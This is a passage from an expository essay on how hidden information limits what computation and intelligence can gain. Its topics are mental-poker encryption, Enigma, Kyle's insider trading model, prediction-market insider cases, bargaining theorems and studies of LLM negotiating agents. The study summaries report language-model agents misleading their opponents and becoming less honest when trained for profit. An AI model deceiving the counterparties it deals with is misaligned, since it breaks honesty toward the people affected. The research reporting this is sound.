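2. Alice chooses 8 at random and sends it back as Bob's card. He raises it to the 15th power and gets 2.
3. Alice chooses 4 for herself. She adds her own encryption by raising it to the 5th power, which gives 12, and sends that to Bob.
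4. Bob removes his encryption by raising 12 to the 15th power. The result is 13, which still carries Alice's encryption, and he sends it back.
5. Alice raises 13 to the 9th power and gets 3.

Bob now holds 2 and Alice holds 3. She chose both cards without being able to read them, and he saw hers only in encrypted form. After the game, they reveal their secret powers so each can check the other's claims.

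With numbers this small, Alice can cheat by trying every power Bob could have chosen. There are only ten, and only 3 turns the cards 2, 3 and 5 into 8, 4 and 10, so she can find his power and read his card. With a prime hundreds of digits long, no known method would let her find it on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time.

An online poker site that dealt cards this way would not need to keep a readable copy of every player's hand. Cheats at Absolute Poker and UltimateBet exploited such copies.

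### Marked cards and a repair

A player may be able to cheat without finding the key. The computer scientist Richard Lipton soon noticed that this encryption reveals whether a card's number is a square, meaning the remainder when some whole number multiplied by itself is divided by the prime. In the example, 2 and 3 are squares, since 5<sup>2</sup> leaves 2 and 7<sup>2</sup> leaves 3, but 5 is not. Encryption doesn't change this, so the encrypted cards 8 and 4 are squares and 10 is not. Alice can therefore recognize the card 5 without trying any keys, and take it for herself whenever it is the best card. Testing whether a number is a square is quick even for huge primes.

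The players can block this clue by using only squares as cards, but other clues may remain. If they replace 5 with 6, which is a square, Bob's encrypted cards become 8, 4 and 9. Because 2 × 3 = 6, the encrypted 2 and 3 must multiply to give the encrypted 6, and 8 × 4 = 32 leaves a remainder of 9. No other pair of encrypted cards multiplies to give the third, so Alice knows that 9 is the 6, although she can't tell from this which of the other two is the 2 and which is the 3.

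Coppersmith's *Cheating at Mental Poker* shows how a player could exploit such relationships in a full deck. If the players lengthen each card's number with random digits and the cheat chooses those digits, he can create relationships that let him identify the whole encrypted deck with a few thousand multiplications. A careless choice of prime also helps a cheat. Coppersmith estimates that about 87% of randomly chosen primes would let a player identify at least nine of the 52 cards on average. He advises choosing a prime that is one more than twice another prime, as 23 is one more than twice 11.

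Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali presented a more secure repair in 1982. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) explains the encryption behind it, which brings back randomness. The method uses remainders after division by the product of two large primes, and only the recipient knows the primes. The sender encrypts each 1 as a randomly chosen square and each 0 as a randomly chosen non-square, from a set in which the two are hard to tell apart. The recipient can easily tell squares from non-squares using the primes, but nobody knows an efficient way to do so without them. Since each bit has many possible encryptions, the same card looks different each time it is encrypted.

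Goldwasser and Micali prove that anyone who could efficiently learn anything about a message from its encrypted form could also efficiently recognize these squares. They describe the result as a version of Shannon's perfect secrecy for opponents with limited computing power. The secrecy depends on the assumption that recognizing the squares is hard, which nobody has proved.

The original impossibility proof does not apply to three or more players. Fortune and Merritt explain that Bob and Charles together must have enough information to work out Alice's hand, but neither needs enough alone. Bárány and Füredi used this in 1983 to design a deal that hides the cards by dividing the information among the players instead of relying on difficult calculations. However, any two players who pool their information can read everyone's hand. Fortune and Merritt prevent this with a trusted "card salesman",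 who shuffles at the start and then takes no further part.

### When computation supplies the missing facts

Codebreakers can sometimes compute what their opponents believe is hidden. During the Second World War, German forces encrypted radio messages with Enigma, a machine whose operators changed its settings every day. The army's version had about 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible settings, roughly as many as a 67-bit key, which was too many for anyone at the time to try them all.

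The British used a better method. Most of Enigma's possible settings came from a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters. Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed a machine, the bombe, that could reject many settings at once without trying each plugboard arrangement. This left only about a million arrangements of Enigma's rotating wheels to test. The codebreakers first guessed a phrase in the message, such as the opening of a routine weather report. The bombe then looked for wheel arrangements that could have produced the encrypted text from that phrase. Anyone with a radio could record the encrypted messages, but learning the enemy's orders and positions from them required the right method and machines.

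This success depended on leaked and captured material as well as computation. A German official sold Enigma documents to French intelligence in the early 1930s, and the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski used them to work out the machine's internal wiring. In 1941, the British captured an Enigma machine and codebooks from a German submarine. After the German navy added a fourth wheel for its Atlantic submarines in February 1942, the British could read few of their messages until December.

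A large quantum computer could also expose secrets protected by public-key encryption. In this kind of encryption, anyone can use the recipient's published key to encrypt a message, but only the recipient has the private key needed to read it. The published key determines the private one, so only the difficulty of calculating the private key protects the message. In 1994, Peter Shor found a fast method for a quantum computer to factor large numbers, which would break RSA, a widely used public-key system. A related method would break most of the others then in use. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take eight hours on a machine with 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025, Gidney estimated that a machine with fewer than a million qubits could do it in less than a week.

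Nobody has publicly demonstrated a quantum computer that could do this. But an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them if such a machine becomes available, so information that must stay secret for decades may already be at risk. In 2024, the United States standards agency NIST published its first replacements designed to resist quantum attacks. Their security also depends on problems that researchers believe are hard but have not proved hard.

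Quantum computers are much less of a threat to 128-bit keys for ordinary ciphers. The best general method would need about 2<sup>64</sup> steps in sequence, which would take more than 500,000 years at a million steps per second. Splitting the search among 10,000 machines would make it only about 100 times faster. Users can also switch to 256-bit keys. A one-time pad is safe from quantum computers too, because the encrypted message still fits every possible plaintext equally well.

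An opponent who cannot calculate a key may get it another way. A thief can copy it, a clerk can sell it, and a convincing caller can persuade someone to reveal it. Malicious software can read a message before the sender encrypts it or after the recipient decrypts it. A more intelligent opponent might be much better at finding such opportunities, even though intelligence doesn't help in guessing a random key. Perfect secrecy protects only against an opponent who sees nothing but the encrypted message. A player in matching pennies is less exposed because she can toss the coin just before showing it, which leaves no earlier record to steal.

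## Markets: traders who know something others do not

A trader who knows what a share is really worth profits only if her orders depend on that knowledge, so she cannot choose them by coin toss, as a player of matching pennies can to hide her next move. She can, however, hide her orders among other people's if those are unpredictable enough. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) calculates how much she gains by doing so.

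The simplest version of Kyle's model has one round of trading. One trader, the insider, knows what a share will be worth at the end. Random traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to its value, perhaps because they need cash. A price-setter then sees the total order (all purchases minus all sales), but not who ordered what, and fills it at a single price. Competition from other price-setters leaves him no profit on average, so his price equals the expected value of the share given the total order.

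Before trading, the share's value has a mean of *p*<sub>0</sub> and a standard deviation of *σ<sub>v</sub>*. The random traders' combined order averages zero, with a standard deviation of *σ<sub>u</sub>* shares. The value and the order both follow normal distributions, and everyone knows these figures.

### The insider's best order

Suppose the price-setter raises the price by *λ* for each share in the total order. An insider who knows that the share is worth *v* and buys *x* shares expects to pay *p*<sub>0</sub> + *λx* for each, so her expected profit is

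$$(v - p_0 - \lambda x)\,x$$

A larger order raises the price of every share she buys. Her profit is highest when

$$x = \frac{v - p_0}{2\lambda}$$

At that size, her order moves the expected price halfway from its starting point to the true value.

The price-setter can work out her rule too, and he needs a *λ* that makes his price the best estimate of the value. The only one that fits is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad x = \frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_v}(v - p_0)$$

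With this rule, her orders vary exactly as much as the random ones, so his best guess is that half of any total came from her. Bulatov, Kyle and Livdan later proved that the model has no other equilibrium, even if the insider can choose from a wide range of more complicated rules. Averaged over all the values the share might have, her expected profit is

$$\frac{\sigma_v\,\sigma_u}{2}$$

Suppose the share is worth $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $10, and the random orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. The insider then orders 100 shares for every dollar of difference between the share's value and $100, and each share in the total order moves the price by half a cent. If the share is worth $110, she buys 1,000, expects to pay $105 a share and expects to gain $5,000. If it is worth $120, she buys 2,000 and expects to gain $20,000, and if it is worth exactly $100, she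 does nothing. Her average gain over all possible values is $5,000.

Suppose she buys 1,000 shares while the random traders sell 600. The price-setter sees only the net purchases of 400 shares and sets the price at $102. The same total could have come from an insider who bought nothing and random traders who bought 400, or from an insider who sold 200 and random traders who bought 600. He has already weighed all these possibilities correctly, so a faster computer would not improve his price. If he could see her order separately, he could work out the value exactly and she would earn nothing.

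Seeing the price still halves the uncertainty about the value, measured by the variance. The variance falls from 100 to 50, which cuts the standard deviation from $10 to about $7. This reduction does not depend on how much the random traders trade. If their orders double in size, the informed trader doubles hers, and her profit doubles while the price reveals as much as before.

The random traders bear the whole loss. When they happen to buy 1,000 shares, their order pushes the price up by $5, but the shares are worth no more on average, so they lose $5,000. Over many rounds, they lose an average of $5,000 per round, and the price-setter breaks even.

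The insider also needs some skill, although calculating the right order takes only one multiplication. If she ordered half as much as she should while the price-setter kept to his rule, she would earn three quarters of the available profit. If she ordered twice as much as she should, she would push the expected price to the true value and earn nothing.

With many rounds of trading, she has to avoid revealing what she knows too soon, like the informed player in Aumann and Maschler's repeated games. Kyle shows that when trading is continuous, she releases her information at a steady rate, and the price reaches the true value only at the close. If the random traders' total orders for the day still have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, she can expect to earn $10,000, twice what she earns in a single round.

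### Why prices cannot reveal everything

Kyle's insider gets her information free, but most traders have to pay for theirs. Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that this rules out a perfectly informative price. If the price revealed everything informed traders knew, nobody would pay for information they could get from the price. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and someone could profit by becoming informed. The market therefore has no equilibrium without random variation to hide what informed traders know.

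With some random variation, traders keep paying for information until the gain from it just covers the cost. Kyle's model can illustrate this if several traders each learn the value and place their orders separately. The table uses the same standard deviations as before, $10 and 1,000 shares.

| Traders who know the value | Uncertainty the price reveals | Average profit for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $5,000 |
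| 2 | 67% | $2,357 |
| 4 | 80% | $1,000 |
| 10 | 91% | $287 |
| 100 | 99% | $10 |

If learning the value costs $1,000, four traders can do it without losing money, and the price removes 80% of the uncertainty about the value. If the cost falls to $10, nearly 100 traders can, and the price removes almost all of it. Grossman and Stiglitz likewise find that cheaper information makes prices more informative, though they could prove this only for a particular kind of risk-averse trader.

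The cost could also be for a calculation. A trader who spends $1,000 on computing to estimate a company's value from its published accounts is in the same position as one who spends $1,000 on a private survey of its customers. Either trader's profit shrinks as rivals do the same work. Computing power is therefore worth most in a market when others have not already used it on the same data.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe this process in the online material for If Anyone Builds It. If a single hedge fund discovered that Nintendo made popular games, it would buy the shares, raising the price until little profit was left. They call Carlsen efficient relative to a weaker chess player, and the price in Kyle's model is likewise efficient relative to everyone except the insider. She knows whether the price is too high or too low because she has information the others lack, and she need not be cleverer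 than they are.

### What illegal tips have earned

*Information networks* (Ahern, 2017) collected the insider trading cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Justice Department filed between 2009 and 2013. The cases cover 1,139 tips among 622 people, who made a total of $928 million. The average stock return from the original leak to the official announcement was 35% over 21 trading days.

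| News in the tip | Average return | Average time until the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 35% | 21 trading days |
| Mergers and takeovers | 43% | 31 days |
| Company earnings | 14% | 11 days |

Tips about drug trials and approvals were worth even more. The D&O Diary's *An Interesting Look at the Characteristics of Insider Traders* (2015), which summarizes an earlier draft of the study, reports that share prices rose an average of 101.2% after good news and fell 38.6% after bad news, in 9.2 days.

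Most of these returns required little analysis. The median trader invested about $200,000 per tip and made about $72,000, or 36%, close to what the stocks returned. Many of the traders worked in finance or ran companies, and others were doctors, engineers and teachers. Ahern found that a trader's age and occupation made no clear difference to how far their trades moved the price. People at the center of larger networks earned higher returns, which Ahern attributes to better tips.

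In March 2007, an analyst at the bank UBS learned through his job that another company would buy the software firm Kronos. He told a friend, who told his roommate's cousin, and the tip reached at least eight more people. Nine days later the companies announced the deal, and the group had made $2.9 million.

On days when insiders traded more, prices also moved toward their post-announcement level, as in Kyle's model. Price moves before the announcement were evidently too small to remove the insiders' profit.

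### Insiders on prediction markets

Prediction markets let people trade directly on events. A "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price is roughly the market's estimate of the probability. In April 2026, American prosecutors brought the first insider trading indictment involving these markets, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026).

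Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an American soldier, is charged with using classified information to profit from bets on the website Polymarket. He helped plan the raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he staked about $33,034 and made a profit of about $409,881, more than 12 times his stake. Infobae's *La defensa del exmilitar acusado de apostar con información sobre la detención* (2026) dates the 13 bets to the seven days before the raid. No court has yet tested these allegations. Van Dyke pleaded not guilty, and The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says* reported in December 2026 that his trial would start on December 7.

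The regulator's civil complaint alleges that he bought more than 436,000 shares that would pay out if Maduro was removed by the end of January, and made over $404,000, according to Investment Executive's *CFTC alleges insider trading on prediction market* (2026). If nearly all the profit came from those shares, they cost about 7 cents each, which implies a market estimate of about a 7% chance that Maduro would be removed by then.

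Better analysis of public evidence could hardly have matched this. An excellent forecaster who put the true chance at 14% and bought at 7 cents would have expected to double her money on average, but also to lose her whole stake six times in seven. Someone who knew the plan faced mainly the risk that the raid would fail or start too late.

The people who sold him those shares may have reasoned well too. Their 7% could have been the right estimate based on public information, and they would still have lost, like the uninformed player in the clairvoyance game. O'Boyle (2026) asks whether they will get their money back in *After DOJ Charged First Prediction Market Insider Trading Case*.

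As with the poker cheats, the size of the win attracted attention. Mondaq's *Bad Bets* (2026) says regulators noticed the trade because it was statistically improbable without inside information. Digi24's *Un militar este judecat la New York pentru pariuri ilegale*, which carries an AFP news agency report, says Polymarket itself identified the bettor and alerted the authorities.

A second case involves many small facts instead of one large one. In May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google software engineer who had bet on which names would top Google's list of trending searches for 2025. According to Carlton Fields' *DOJ and CFTC Run New Routes to Pursue Insider Trading Case* (2026), he bought at least 23 listings with near-perfect accuracy. These too are allegations. A long run of correct bets is much harder to explain by luck than one correct bet at 7%, which is unremarkable among thousands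 of traders.

The evidence of inside knowledge is weaker for bets on the American strikes against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Digi24 reports that several accounts made about $1.2 million by betting on the date hours beforehand. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that the bettors knew of the plans. They might have read public signs of an attack correctly, or guessed.

### The Medallion fund

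The best-known evidence that computation and method can give traders an advantage comes from Medallion, a Renaissance Technologies fund that uses computers to look for statistical patterns in markets. The firm's founder, Jim Simons, was a mathematician and former Cold War codebreaker. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, without a losing year, based on figures from Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Unsolved Mystery of the Medallion Fund's Success* reports one losing year after fees and adds that much of what Simons and his staff did remains secret.

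The fund had advantages besides computation. In remarks published in 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, Zuckerman lists "better data" alongside talented staff, unusual management, a focus on medium-speed trades and a limit on the fund's size. He does not say there what the data were or how much they contributed. His book describes staff collecting and cleaning long records of past prices, many of which rivals could also have gathered. If the fund mainly extracted more from such records than others did, its advantage was in method and computation, but any records that nobody else could get would have given it an advantage in information too.

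Zuckerman also calls plentiful, cheap borrowing an overlooked key to the returns. Borrowing lets a fund turn a small advantage into a large reported return. If a fund held $5 of investments for every $1 of its own money, it would need to earn only about 13% on those investments, plus enough to cover the interest on its loans, to report a return of 66%. Medallion's steady results made this borrowing possible, since lenders would be reluctant to finance a fund that often lost money.

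Renaissance's expertise did not produce Medallion's usual returns in all of the firm's funds. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) reports that Medallion gained 25% after fees in 2016, a slow year for the fund, while two larger Renaissance funds gained 21.5% and 10.7%. Keeping Medallion small probably helped its returns, because large orders move prices against the trader, as the insider's orders do in Kyle's model.

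### What the two records support

Medallion's return of 66% a year amounts to about 4% over 21 trading days. The average tip in Ahern's cases returned 35% over the same period, more than eight times as much, and that figure excludes any gains from borrowing. A valuable secret seems to earn far more per trade than even exceptional analysis. But each tip worked only once, and the trader then needed another, while Medallion could look for new patterns every day and kept earning for 31 years.

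Both samples exaggerate insiders' profits. Investigators are more likely to notice insiders who win a lot, and they have little reason to pursue someone whose tip about a merger turned out to be wrong. Ahern thinks his sample contains too few small, opportunistic traders and too many wealthy executives and fund managers whose trades move prices. The sample is not reliable evidence about insiders who took modest profits and escaped notice.

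Medallion attracts attention because it did better than thousands of other funds, and among that many, some would do well by luck alone. A fund with a 75% chance of making money each year would have about one chance in 7,500 of going 31 years without a loss, so one of 10,000 such funds might well do it. Luck is a much poorer explanation for an average return of 66% a year. Even so, this is one firm's record, and the typical return on computing power in markets could be close to zero after costs.

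Information and computing power also interact, because traders can use computation to infer what insiders know. Kyle's price-setter already does this using only the total of all orders. In a real market, he may also see the size and timing of individual orders. Suppose software lets him recognize enough of the random orders that the rest have a standard deviation of 500 shares instead of 1,000. The insider's expected profit then falls from $5,000 to $2,500, and the random traders' expected losses fall by the same amount.

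Other traders can profit from the same inference. Suppose a new account suddenly buys many shares at 7 cents each, betting on an event that depends on a government secret. An observer who thinks that one such account in ten belongs to an insider who is certain of the outcome should raise her estimate of the event's probability from 7% to about 16%. If she can still buy at 7 cents, she will more than double her money on average. She can do this without a source inside the government, but only if someone with inside information trades first and she can distinguish that trade from ordinary betting.

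## Bargaining when each side knows only its own price

In Kyle's market, every dollar the insider gains comes from the random traders. When two people haggle over a used bicycle, though, both can lose by keeping their limits secret. Suppose the owner would accept anything above $50 and the buyer would pay up to $70. Any price in between leaves both better off. But if the owner claims to need $65 and the buyer claims to have a limit of $55, they may part without a deal and lose the $20 they could have shared.

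### Two sealed offers

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyzed a simple form of this problem. The seller writes down an asking price and the buyer writes down a bid, without seeing each other's offers. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise the seller keeps the item. Suppose the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c*, the least she would accept, are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $100. The buyer knows only *v*, and the seller knows only *c*.

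Honest offers would bring about every worthwhile trade, but a trader can expect to gain more by making a dishonest one. A buyer who values the item at $90 and faces an honest seller can expect to gain $20.25 by bidding $90. If he bids $60, he loses the trades with sellers whose costs are between $60 and $90, but he pays less to all the others, and his expected gain rises to $27.

The seller has the same reason to exaggerate, and each trader must allow for the other's exaggeration. In the equilibrium where both use straight-line rules, the offers are

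$$\text{bid} = \tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}, \qquad \text{asking price} = \tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The buyer's rule follows from weighing a slightly higher bid. Under the seller's rule, asking prices start at 1/4 and are equally likely at every level up to 11/12. A buyer who raises his bid *b* by a tiny amount gains some trades with sellers who ask almost exactly *b*, each worth *v* − *b* to him. He also pays half the increase to every seller who asks between 1/4 and *b*. The two effects balance when

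$$v - b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(b - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)$$

which gives the rule above. The same reasoning gives the seller's rule.

The bid reaches the asking price only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4, or $25. The bicycle buyer bids $55 and the owner asks $58.33, so they don't trade. If the buyer valued the bicycle at $80, he would bid $61.67 and they would trade at $60.

Small differences between value and cost are more common than large ones. A difference of *d* has density 1 − *d*, so the average gains that the traders realize and the average gains available are

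$$\int_{1/4}^{1} d(1-d)\,dd = \frac{9}{64}, \qquad \int_{0}^{1} d(1-d)\,dd = \frac{1}{6}$$

The traders therefore realize about 84% of the possible gains. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones worth least.

The table shows average gains per pair, counting pairs that don't trade.

| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
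| Honest | Honest | $8.33 | $8.33 | 100% |
| Best reply to an honest seller | Honest | $11.11 | $3.70 | 89% |
| Equilibrium | Equilibrium | $7.03 | $7.03 | 84% |

Two honest traders both do better than two skilled ones, but either could gain by being the only one to exaggerate.

### Why better rules cannot recover the loss

Different rules for bargaining might seem able to recover the missing 16%. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can, under these conditions:

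- One seller has a single indivisible object, and there is one possible buyer.
- The value and the cost are independent, each can fall anywhere in its range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both traders care only about their average gain in money.
- Either trader can refuse to take part if they expect to lose.
- Nobody else puts in money.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

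The theorem covers every procedure, including rounds of haggling, because a broker could imitate any of them. The broker would ask both traders for their true figures, work out what each would have done in the original game and impose the result. A trader who could gain by lying to the broker could also have gained in the original game by acting on the false figure, so Myerson and Satterthwaite needed to examine only procedures in which both traders report honestly to a broker.

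Getting honest figures costs the broker money because each trader can profit from misstating theirs. Suppose the broker wants a trade whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's cost. The buyer has no reason to lie if his report affects whether he buys but not what he pays, so the broker can charge him the seller's cost. For the same reason, the broker can pay the seller the buyer's value. In the bicycle example, the buyer would pay $50, the owner would receive $70, and the broker would have to supply the other $20. Over all pairs, the shortfall averages 1/6, or $16.67, which equals the entire average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no arrangement with a smaller average shortfall would work.

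They also show that no procedure can realize more of the possible gains in this example than the sealed-offer equilibrium, which realizes 84%. A fixed price of $50, which each trader accepts or refuses, realizes 75% and requires no strategy, so the best possible procedure would add only 9 percentage points. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, proves more generally that when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, a fixed price can realize at least half the possible gains.

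When bargainers can keep negotiating, not knowing each other's prices may delay a deal rather than prevent it. In Cramton's *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, traders who expect large gains settle earlier than those who expect small gains, and the inefficiency grows as traders become less certain of each other's prices.

The theorem would still apply to more intelligent bargainers, because it already assumes that they calculate perfectly. Intelligence could still help a trader infer the other's limit from public records or past deals. The ranges in the theorem describe the uncertainty that remains after such inferences. If the inferences narrowed the ranges until the buyer's lowest possible value was above the seller's highest possible cost, a price between the two would always benefit both traders.

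### What does recover it

An outside subsidy can recover the whole loss. In the example, the subsidy would have to average $16.67 per pair to bring about extra trades worth $2.60. The traders keep the subsidy, so it isn't wasted, but they cannot fund it from their own gains.

A seller who can show an audited record of her costs also no longer has to persuade anyone that they are high. Sellers with the highest costs gain most from showing their records, so a buyer will suspect that a seller who shows nothing has lower costs. Sellers with the next-highest costs then have a reason to show theirs, and so on down the range. This works only if proof is cheap and the buyer knows that the seller has it. Even when the seller's cost and the buyer's value are both public, the two must still agree on how to divide the gain from trade.

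A third remedy is competition. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) cites a series of proofs that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. A trader who exaggerates in a large market hardly moves the price and mainly risks losing the trade.

The theorem's conclusion can also fail when its other assumptions don't hold. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the cost is either 1 or 4 and the value is either 0 or 3, with nothing in between. Every worthwhile trade then happens at a fixed price of 2. Garratt and Pycia drop the assumption about money and find that efficient trade is possible when private information has only a modest effect on the traders' preferences.

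### An auction that is hard even with honest bids

When several items are sold together, the best outcome can be hard to compute even when nobody hides anything. Suppose an auctioneer has four plots of land, A to D, and developers bid for adjoining pairs. One offers $10 million for A and B, another $12 million for B and C, and a third $10 million for C and D. The best choice is to reject the highest bid, which overlaps with both of the others, and accept those two for a total of $20 million.

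This is easy to see with three bids, but 60 bids can form more than a billion billion combinations. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that a procedure that solved every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems, including factoring large numbers. Nobody has found such a procedure or proved that none exists.

The bids already determine the best allocation, so the auctioneer's uncertainty is logical, and faster computers and better methods can reduce it. Programs can often solve auctions with thousands of bids by ruling out many combinations at once. The standard payment rule, which makes honest bidding each bidder's best choice, relies on finding the best allocation. If the program has to settle for one that is merely good, a bidder may gain by lying.

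### Stronger and weaker AI agents

Language models can now haggle for people, so researchers can change the bargainer while keeping the goods and instructions the same. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) did this with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee had a $100 budget, and Claude agents then spent a week trading for them without human intervention.

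The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees exchanged the goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus runs, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

An Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference. Each person's agent worked from the same interview in every run, so the price differences came from the models and not from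 what they were told about their owners' wishes.

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, and gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results, a split that chance would often produce. This was a small pilot, and all the participants were volunteer employees of the company that makes both models.

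*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that paired models from different companies. Five models from 2025 played every role against one another in 15,000 negotiations over listed products, each knowing only its own price limit. OpenAI's o3 captured 77% of the available gain as a seller and 47% as a buyer, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 58% and 24%. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. o3 then made large concessions to close the deal.

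When a worthwhile trade existed, the models made a deal in 86% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and its role. In the sealed-offer equilibrium, traders complete only 56% of worthwhile trades, though the two settings have different rules and price ranges. The high rate doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because their theorem applies to bargainers in equilibrium, and these agents may have accepted offers that more strategic bargainers would have refused. When no worthwhile trade existed and o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 even sold below its cost in 11.5% of negotiations.

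### Agents that know the other side's limit

Knowing the other side's price limit did not reliably help the agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026). Five models bargained over cheap groceries and household goods, with each model playing both buyer and seller. The study ran 320 trials per model, varying whether the buyer, the seller, both or neither knew the other's limit.

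When only one side knew the other's limit, the uninformed side got between 58% and 70% of the gain, although theory predicts that the informed side should get most of it. Every model did worse, both as buyer and as seller, when it alone knew the other's limit than when neither side knew the other's. The researchers found that informed agents made concessions toward the ambitious opening offers of uninformed ones. The informed agents also tended to mislead their opponents, according to another language model that scored the conversations, but gained little from it.

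Nearly all of these negotiations ended in a deal. This isn't evidence against the theorem either, because the range of possible seller's limits never overlapped the range of possible buyer's limits. For a bag of rice, the seller's limit was always below $2.10 and the buyer's always above it, so a price of $2.10 would always have worked for both. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to maximize their profits, the agents made better deals but became less honest. Training both sides together lowered the total gain, as happens in the sealed-offer example when traders go from honest to skilled.

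Other studies suggest that agents lack a good method for using what they know. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents what the other side wanted. The agents described those preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), even sellers in a weak position opened with extremely high prices.

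Full disclosure can reduce the total gain. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models in several kinds of market, mostly with copies of the same model trading with one another. In one market, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price. Claude Opus 5.5 realized 94.6% of the possible gains when agents knew only how the traders ranked by value and cost, but 64.1% when they knew everyone's exact figures. For Grok 4.7, the share fell from 97.4% to 62.1%.

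Disclosure made these agents demand better prices for themselves, and some buyers and sellers who could both have gained then failed to trade. Each agent could submit only one price, so it could not soften its demand afterward. In a different market, where two agents exchanged goods over several messages, exact figures raised Claude Sonnet 5's share from 72.1% to 85.6% but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 97.7% to 90.8%.

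### A weaker agent with a private fact

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, came closer to testing private information against a stronger model. In their 9,840 negotiations, the buyer knew whether demand for a product was high or low, and the seller did not. Some paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini.

| Seller, who does not know demand | Buyer, who knows demand | Buyer's share of the gain |
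|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% |

The stronger model took almost two thirds of the gain from trade against a weaker opponent that had more information. But the buyer always had the private information, so the results do not show how much that information was worth. GPT-5.2 also took most of the gain when it sold to a copy of itself, which suggests that these models bargain better as sellers under these instructions.

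The order was less clear between companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was among the most capable models tested, but kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the leading models from OpenAI and Google. The delay costs given to the agents mattered more than the choice of model. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when delay was much more costly for the buyer to about 67% when it was much more costly for the seller.

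None of these figures shows how much stronger a model must be to make up for a fact that only its opponent knows. Erdogan and colleagues found that more information could also worsen outcomes between different models. To measure the value of a private fact, researchers would need to give the fact to the weaker of two models, then to the stronger, then to neither, and have each model play both roles every time.

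## Forecasting: what more thinking can and cannot supply

A forecaster may lack facts that nobody has, whereas a bargainer may lack a fact because the other side is keeping it secret. A month before an election, some voters have not made up their minds, so even a pollster who could question every voter would still be unsure of the result. More thinking helps a forecaster use the available facts, but it helps them see less far ahead when the future depends more on details too small or too scattered to measure. This limit can be severe, as it is in pinball.

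### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a 2023 analysis for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger calculated how far ahead anyone could predict the path of a ball bouncing among three round disks at the top of a pinball table. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are at least *L* = 5 cm wide. Heninger simplifies the problem by assuming a flat, frictionless table, so the ball travels in straight lines at constant speed and reflects off the disks like light off a mirror. The player wants to keep the ball among the disks for as long as possible.

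Suppose the ball's path is a small distance *d* to one side of where the player thinks it is. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits a part of the surface that faces a slightly different way. The difference in angle is at least *d*/*R*, and the bounce doubles it. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the error has grown to at least

$$d_1 = \frac{2L}{R}\,d = 5d$$

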